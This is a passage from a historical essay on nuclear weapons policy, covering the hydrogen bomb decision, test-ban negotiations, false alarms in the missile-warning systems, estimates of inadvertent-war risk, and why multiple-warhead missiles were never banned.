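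Fitzpatrick regards computing as the bottleneck that held up the American hydrogen bomb, and she has good evidence that scientists at the time agreed. Teller complained to von Neumann in May 1950 of a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the Super, which he blamed partly on the lack of fast computers. But shortages of tritium and people, which her longer history also covers, were bottlenecks too. Mark counted only eight theorists on his staff at the end of 1946. The first convincing evidence against the Super came from a hand calculation. A better computer in 1946 would presumably have produced the same evidence earlier, but this would have sped up the bomb only if it had led someone to the new design sooner.

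Full calculations of the Super came too late to matter. According to Mark, the first two were done on the Princeton machine in 1953, but Fitzpatrick says that nobody completed one until the late 1960s. The Soviet program is another reason not to overstate the importance of computers, since people at desk calculators did most of the calculations for its first thermonuclear bomb.

Still, the machines improved quickly. Von Neumann estimated that capacity doubled every year overall, and in one case he knew of, it had grown even faster, increasing three- or four-thousandfold since 1946.

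### The proposal to postpone the first test

In 1952 some of the same advisers tried again to stop the weapon. Acheson, by then secretary of state, had appointed a panel on disarmament led by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. The panel suggested postponing the first test and asking the Soviet Union to agree that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb.

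A ban on tests would have avoided the problem that had ruined the Baruch Plan. No country was likely to rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and other countries could detect a test that large from outside its borders. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could go ahead with its own test. Bush also objected to the date of the American test, three days before a presidential election, because the next president would have to deal with the results of a decision he had not made.

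Senior officials rejected the proposal in October. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, wanted them to drop the idea and destroy any papers on it. The officials distrusted Stalin, the Korean War was still going on, and ships and thousands of men were already in the Pacific. Nobody put the offer to the Soviet government, so how it would have responded is unknown.

### The tests and the error at Bikini

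The table lists the most important early tests. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10.4 | Two-stage device, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 0.4 | Single-stage bomb, with most of its energy from fission |
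| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo | 15 | Two-stage device with solid fuel |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 | Two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

Mike used liquid deuterium, which had to stay extremely cold. Castle Bravo used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which made a practical weapon possible. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

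About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The designers wanted this tritium to fuse with the deuterium. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But a sufficiently fast neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb made far more tritium than they expected. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. A faster computer would not have prevented the error, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction.

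Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

Physicists had also considered a much worse outcome, that a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and cause human extinction. Gregory Breit's group at Yale checked and extended earlier calculations by Teller and Emil Konopinski. According to Mark, this work continued to indicate that ignition was probably impossible, and that any planned bomb fell short of the necessary conditions by several factors of ten. The Bravo designers' error, a factor of two and a half, was far smaller than that margin, but the margin was reliable only if physicists had understood the relevant reactions.

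### Would restraint have delayed the Soviet bomb?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice in 1949. The Soviet test of 1953 was no more powerful than a large fission bomb. The United States had exploded a 0.5-megaton fission bomb in November 1952, and by 1953 it had more than a thousand warheads, against perhaps a hundred on the Soviet side. York thought that if Americans had waited for the Soviet test before starting serious work, they would have had a two-stage bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union or, at worst, slightly later. He also thought that the Soviet programme would probably have moved more slowly without the American tests.

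Evidence from Soviet archives and memoirs, most of it public only since the late 1980s, counts against that second point. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Soviet theoretical work on thermonuclear weapons from 1946. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm began work in 1948. Later that year, more than a year before Truman's decision, its member Andrei Sakharov proposed the basic design of the 1953 bomb. In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who oversaw the project. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

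American restraint in 1950 would therefore probably not have prevented the Soviet test of 1953. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the bomb of 1955. Soviet scientists worked out the two-stage design only in the spring of 1954, after Mike and Bravo had proved that multi-megaton explosions were possible, and knowing this may have encouraged them to give up less promising designs. A treaty against testing might also have held them back more than a unilateral American pause, especially after Stalin's death in March 1953.

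York's claim that waiting was safe could hold even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, provided the United States could have caught up quickly. If a new American programme had started in August 1953 and taken 20 months, as the real one did after the breakthrough, it would have produced a test by April 1955, ahead of the Soviet Union. But someone would first have had to find the two-stage design. Ulam and Teller found it after a year of intense work under Truman's order, during which Mark's staff of theorists grew from 22 to 35. York was probably right that a delay of a few months would have mattered little to a country with so many atomic bombs, but no one could have assured Truman that the delay would be that short.

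### What governments had achieved by 1963

Political institutions did change in these years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons work from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1948 Truman's government confirmed that only the president could order the use of a nuclear weapon. The armed forces later took custody of most of the bombs, but in 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops there could not use them without a code.

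The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a modest successor to the Baruch Plan. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects plants and materials to check that governments do not use them to make weapons. It had no power over the bombs of countries that already had them, and by 1963 it had inspected only a few small reactors.

The Bravo test did the most to bring about a treaty. A month later, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing, and protests grew as scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, but no treaty required the pause, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The next month it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

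Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban because small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which also led to the Moscow–Washington hotline, the governments left underground tests out of the agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect violations there without inspectors, which was close to the reasoning of Fermi and Rabi in 1949 and the Oppenheimer panel in 1952.

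The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. The United States had its first usable hydrogen bombs in early 1954, so political institutions lagged the weapon by a little under ten years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in force from 1961, had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, where no country was testing.

The three original parties never again tested above ground, and fallout dropped sharply. France and China refused to join the treaty and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980. Underground testing remained legal, and the United States conducted about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. The treaty did not limit how many hydrogen bombs a country could build, how powerful they could be, or how quickly its missiles could deliver them.

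## False alarms from missile-warning computers, 1960–1995

A bomber of the 1950s needed hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, so an officer who doubted a radar echo had time to send up a fighter to look. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. From about 1959, when both countries had such missiles, each needed to detect launches thousands of miles away, predict where the warheads would land and tell several command posts within minutes. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system for the Senate and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that nobody could do this without computers, and that such a complex system would always produce some errors. An error could itself be dangerous, because a government that believed a false report might launch its own missiles in reply.

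### The half hour between launch and impact

By the late 1970s the United States relied on two kinds of sensor to detect a missile attack. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after ignition, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A fault or natural event that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive with much less warning.

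The data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon and its backup post in Maryland. If anything resembled an attack, the four posts began a telephone conference, which could go through three levels:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
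- A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president, who alone could order a nuclear strike.

No real alarm had reached the third level by October 1980. President Carter had taken part in a simulated one in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2024). His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, estimated that Carter would have perhaps three to seven minutes to decide how to respond to a real attack. The launch crews would then have had to receive his order and launch their missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

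At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, learned that a West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer doubted the report because no second radar confirmed it and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom thought he could have connected the president to the call instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for the president to make a confident decision.

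### Why governments keep the option to launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Governments keep the option mainly because the enemy knows where their land-based missile silos are and could destroy many of the missiles with accurate warheads. An attack on the capital might also kill everyone with authority to retaliate. If the enemy expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive, it has less to gain by striking them. The option mattered more to the Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, than to the United States, which had a larger share on submarines.

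The weakness of the argument is that a country with submarines safely at sea can still retaliate after being hit, so it can wait to confirm that the attack is real. Launching early protects the missiles in silos but leaves officers less time to check the warning. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear planning, believed that the United States weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation when it built a "launch under attack" option into its war plans in the late 1970s. The option does not require a president to launch, and none has used it.

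### The Moon over Thule, 1960

The first well-known false alarm came from a new radar at Thule in Greenland. On 5 October 1960, it reported a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar was detecting its own signals reflected from the rising Moon. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, and equipment that expects much nearer targets can mistake this late echo for a quick echo of a later pulse.

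*That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, says that Air Marshal Slemon at NORAD asked his intelligence chief where Khrushchev was, and called off the alert because the Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York. Khrushchev was there, but the National Security Archive notes only that officers quickly understood the alarm to be false. The Archive published excerpts from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 official history by the Institute for Defense Analyses that documents the alarm. A 1973 book, reproduced on the Danish website Det danske Fredsakademi, gives a more lurid version with fuelled missiles and "fingers" on buttons. It also calls the radar White Alice, which was the name of a communications network in Alaska.

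### Test data on live screens, 1979–1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow entered the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, since NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Four months after the alarm, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

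Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the display conflicted with the satellites and radars. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

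Later accounts are more alarming. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, which contradicts Brown's memo. The memo is stronger evidence, because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm for a president who could check it, but he also had reason to reassure Carter. At least one other official record seems less reassuring. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with a clear verdict within six minutes.

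Sources disagree about the date of the best-known false alarm of the period. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits a call at three in the morning better, and SAC's screen did show 2,020 missiles that night. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so he may have mixed details from both alarms.

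Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system twice in two days, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records. On 5 March a radar computer in California treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as if it were live. A general was monitoring both tests, and officers recognised each error at once, so the test data caused no reaction.

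### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified records. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time and may be off by a minute or so because the records differ.

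| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With the display clear, SAC has crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
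| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as already landed.

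The alert's half-hour length is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already said twice that there was no threat. The conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off and stay up for several hours, even though NORAD had judged the warning false.

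NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. The formal conference ended after four minutes, but SAC kept its own alert going for 17. Some doubt about the cause remains. In July Brown wrote to Carter that the suspect chip would not fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig also points out that twos in place of zeros do not explain a display of 6 missiles on 6 June, or one of 9,000 during a six-second glitch on 28 May.

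### How common false alarms were

From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences. Most dealt with harmless heat sources or rocket launches, and some with changes to the sensors. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference: the falling rocket body, the November test data, the faulty chip, and a Soviet training exercise. In that exercise, on 15 March 1980, a submarine fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

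These figures leave out errors that arose inside the computers or communications. NORAD thought there were two or three such errors a year but had kept no records of them before June 1980, which made it hard to learn from them.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money. After the November alarm, it got a separate $16 million test centre.

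GAO also found deeper problems with the computer system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared the work of building it. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not meant for continuous, immediate processing. The system was five years late. GAO found no evidence that federal purchasing rules had caused the delays or the false alarms, although Hart and Goldwater had partly blamed the rules for such delays.

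### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

Less evidence is available about Soviet false alarms. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

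The error came at a bad time, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. A secret 1990 report by an American intelligence board, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" that year. But the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. He could not launch missiles, and senior officers would have had to accept the warning and pass it on. The account also depends heavily on what he and his former colleagues said years later.

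On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket climbing off northern Norway. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, but its speed and separating stages resembled those of an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The operators soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

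President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to the military command, for the first time. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes the incident as a near miss. Yeltsin's statement is the main public evidence that it was one, and Russia's leaders had much less reason to expect an attack in 1995 than Soviet leaders had in 1983. Unlike in the chip and test-data alarms, the radar had correctly detected a launch, so a phone call to the radar station would have helped where better electronics would not.

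### Can engineering remove the danger?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have what he called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so fast that there is little time to stop a failure from spreading. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

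The American alarms fit that last point well. NORAD's line checks caused the first June alarm, and its tests caused the November and March alarms. The second June alarm came while staff were looking for the cause of the first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that military organisations have reasons not to learn from accidents, since blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician lets them avoid asking whether they designed the system badly. According to the National Security Archive, he also argued that the same alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. That was plausible because the Soviet launches of 15 March came only eleven weeks before the chip failed.

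Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had correctly evaluated the machine's mistakes. They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines protects it and is easy to reverse. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of near-disaster are exaggerated. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

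Using more than one kind of sensor is a powerful safeguard if their errors are independent. Suppose the satellites and the radars each report a false attack once a year, at random, and each error lasts ten minutes. The errors would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But the calculation fails if one fault can affect both reports, or if something real, such as a research rocket, triggers both sensors. In 1980, only the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, and the other posts depended on NORAD's computers for the result.

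People are a weaker check than the officials suggested. Officers reached the right conclusion every time, usually within minutes. But Podvig observes that SAC's staff acted on a screen of random numbers because their checklist required it, even though they could see direct sensor data that showed no attack. He thinks human involvement guarantees little if procedures are written on the assumption that an attack may come at any moment.

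Both sides agreed there would be more false alarms, and Brown himself told Carter to expect another. They disagreed about whether one could get past every check. Most of these alarms happened in fairly calm periods, and for such periods the record supports the optimists. It is much weaker evidence about an alarm during a war or a severe crisis, when leaders might be expecting an attack and one with only five missiles might not seem absurd.

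### Estimating the risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how likely the United States or Russia was to launch nuclear weapons after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Its median estimate was about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 per cent (one in 5,000) to 7 per cent (one in 14).

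They used a fault tree, which breaks an accident into the events that must happen for it to occur. False alarms arrive at random at some average rate, which is called a Poisson process. Each alarm must then pass through every level of conference, and the leaders must decide to launch. The model treats calm and tense periods separately. In a simplified form, the yearly risk is

*r* × (*c* × *p*₁ + *t* × *p*₂)

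where *r* is the number of false alarms a year that reach the leaders, *c* and *t* are the shares of time that are calm and tense, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that leaders launch in each. Take some invented figures: one such alarm every 20 years, tension 2 per cent of the time, and a chance of launching of 1 per cent in calm and 30 per cent in tension. The risk is then about 0.08 per cent a year, and nearly two-fifths of it comes from the short periods of tension.

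There are no data for the last steps in the model. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems and launch procedures had stayed much the same for 37 years, since about 1975. If no false alarm reached a president in that time, the usual statistical test would still allow a rate as high as 8 per cent a year. That record also cannot show how a president would respond, so the model relies on assumptions about the response. Public information about Soviet and Russian alarms is also scarce. The 0.9 per cent figure is an estimate that depends on assumptions, though it is useful for showing which steps matter most.

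GCRI, the researchers' institute, also used the model to compare ways to reduce the risk. Keeping forces on lower alert part of the time helped, but GCRI cautioned that someone should first study how this would affect other dangers, including deliberate nuclear war. Governments have not done much of this work. RAND later found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

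### What changed, and how quickly

Procedures changed fastest. On 12 June 1980, nine days after the first chip alarm, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. By October NORAD had changed the format of its line checks, added software to catch errors in messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. The separate test centre began work less than 11 months after the November 1979 alarm.

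Replacing the computers took far longer. NORAD had planned to have new ones by 1988, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that no phase of the Air Force's five modernisation programmes was operational in July 1989, after almost eight years of development.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and less than three years after the Thule false alarm. The link opened that August. It carried typed text that both sides had to translate, so it was better suited to a crisis lasting days than to a warning lasting minutes.

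The first agreement to deal directly with false alarms took effect on 30 September 1971, eleven years after Thule. Each side promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, to tell the other at once if its warning system detected unidentified objects that might create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of missile tests that went beyond its territory towards the other. A secret protocol, signed in 1976 and in force from March 1977, updated the arrangements for emergency messages, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

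Agreements like these did not ensure that the governments talked usefully. Five days after the alarm of November 1979, which the American press had reported, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". The United States took nearly three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". In 1988 the two countries agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of their long-range missiles, but the agreement did not cover the Norwegian research rocket launched in 1995.

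No treaty has ever prohibited launch on warning, so the institutional lag for that practice is still growing. The 1971 agreement did reduce some of the danger.

In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share warning data. American and Russian officers sat together at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the change of date caused computer errors. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries could have compared data during an alarm. They planned to open it within about a year, but the two sides argued over taxes and legal liability, relations then worsened, and the centre never opened.

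## Guidance computers and multiple-warhead missiles, 1970–2026

A government gains from launching on warning only if it expects to lose its missiles by waiting. In the early 1960s a typical intercontinental missile landed a kilometre or more from its target and would probably have left a buried silo intact. Missiles then became far more accurate, and in June 1970 the United States deployed the Minuteman III, the first missile to carry several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). Greater accuracy and MIRVs both depended on computers small enough to fly inside the missile.

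### How one missile hits several targets

A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space, so where it lands depends almost entirely on its position and velocity at release. At intercontinental range, an error of 0.3 metres a second in a speed of about 7,000 metres a second can move the landing point by more than a kilometre.

Instruments on board a missile measure its acceleration and orientation. The computer adds up the accelerations to find the missile's velocity and position, compares them with the planned course, steers, and shuts off the engine at the right moment. An enemy cannot jam this system because it needs no outside signal. Early Soviet missiles took steering commands from the ground by radio, but those of the mid-1970s carried digital computers, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American programme.

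A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small final stage called a bus, which has its own thrusters. The bus follows a path that ends at the first target, releases a warhead, then does the same for each remaining target (Kaur 2022). Changing the bus's velocity by a few tens of metres a second can move the landing point by more than 100 kilometres.

The table gives approximate public estimates of American missiles' accuracy, because the official figures are secret. The "typical miss" is the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land.

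| Missile | In service from | Warheads | Typical miss in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas D | 1959 | 1 | 3,300 |
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Minuteman II | 1965 | 1 | 480 |
| Minuteman III | 1970 | 3 | 390, later 220 |
| Peacekeeper | 1986 | 10 | 90 |

Against a silo, accuracy matters more than explosive power. If a warhead can destroy the silo from a distance *r*, and its typical miss is *c*, its chance of success is roughly

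1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

A warhead that must land within a distance *r* of 400 metres to destroy its target has a 3 per cent chance of doing so if its typical miss is 2,000 metres. The chance rises to 50 per cent if the typical miss is 400 metres and 94 per cent if it is 200. Because *r* grows only with the cube root of explosive power, halving the typical miss raises the chance as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

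Designers could replace one large warhead with several small ones. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single 10-megaton warhead. Together, the ten had a twentieth of the explosive power, but could destroy ten times as many airfields and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many silos.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries ten warheads, one country can aim two warheads at each of the other's silos by firing only 20 missiles. The chance that both warheads fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attack destroys, on average, 96 of the 100 silos.

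| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos destroyed | 80 | 96 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 80 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 20 | 4 |

An attacker with one warhead per missile uses up its own missiles and leaves the victim with 20, while an attacker with ten per missile can destroy almost all of the victim's missiles and still keep a large force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) adds that a missile with many warheads is a more tempting target, since two incoming warheads may destroy ten. Each side then has to worry that the other will fire first.

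The calculation favors the attacker in several ways. It treats the two warheads aimed at each silo as independent, but the first explosion may destroy or deflect the second warhead, and an error in the map of the earth's gravity may push every warhead the same way. If each warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls to 0.5, the same attack destroys 75 silos and leaves the victim 250 warheads. The victim might also launch on warning, and the attack would then hit empty silos. Even in the original example, the four surviving missiles carry 40 warheads, enough to kill millions of people.

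The most important omission from the case against MIRVs is submarines. Potter pointed out in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (1977) that the case dated from 1962, when both countries had few missiles at sea. By 1975 submarines carried 31 per cent of each side's strategic launchers (its long-range missiles and bombers). James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, said in 1974 that even after a devastating Soviet attack the United States could kill over 30 per cent of the Soviet population.

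MIRVs at sea may strengthen deterrence because each surviving submarine can retaliate with more warheads. Potter therefore thought the most desirable MIRV ban was one on land-based missiles. Soviet leaders had more reason to worry than American leaders because, in 1969, three-quarters of Soviet launchers were land-based missiles and the United States was better at hunting submarines.

### Why no ban came in time

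The idea of MIRVs was older than the argument officials often made for them, that they would overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961–62 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, also found MIRVs useful in resisting his generals' demands for more missiles and an American missile defence. MIRVs gave him more warheads without more missiles and helped him show that such a defence would not work.

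Herbert York, who later defended the advice against the hydrogen bomb, thought that no administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs. He traced them to several lines of work, including a rocket stage for launching several satellites, and argued that engineers would have found a way round any barrier. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons". The Soviet Union had released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in its early Venus probes, but did not deploy MIRVs until more than a decade later. York may have been right that someone would have invented MIRVs, but deploying them was a separate decision, which officials made for reasons they stated openly.

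Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), among the most detailed studies of the US multiple-warhead programme, attributes it to a combination of technical opportunity, bureaucratic politics, the preferences of senior officials and uncertainty about the Soviet Union. A ban would have had to satisfy the Air Force and Navy, which could each cover more targets with multiple warheads, and civilian officials, who could avoid buying more missiles. Anyone could also present the programme as a hedge against missile defence.

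To be verifiable, a limit on MIRVs had to be agreed before testing was complete. After that, a country could deploy them without anyone being sure, because satellites and radars could observe test flights but could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told the Senate that even an inspector would need access to the inside of the nose cone. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment.

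There was still time to ban MIRV tests. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), a committee chaired by John McCloy advised the Nixon administration that it could monitor such a ban without inspectors. Instead, the two governments made offers that protected their own programmes. The American proposal banned deployment but let the United States keep making and storing the MIRVs it had tested. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed tests, which the Soviet Union still needed. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes a later passage by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wrote that cynics might suspect the two sides of co-operating.

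The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of land- and submarine-based missile launchers for five years. As Davis and Schilling (1973) noted, it did not control improvements to the missiles. The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, restricted missile defences. This removed the main public argument for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser during the SALT I talks, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In the Arms Control Wonk article, Michael Krepon doubts that Kissinger was being candid, because everyone involved could foresee the growth in warheads. He thinks Nixon and Kissinger accepted it because Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. William Hyland, a close Kissinger aide, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision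 of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defence, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.
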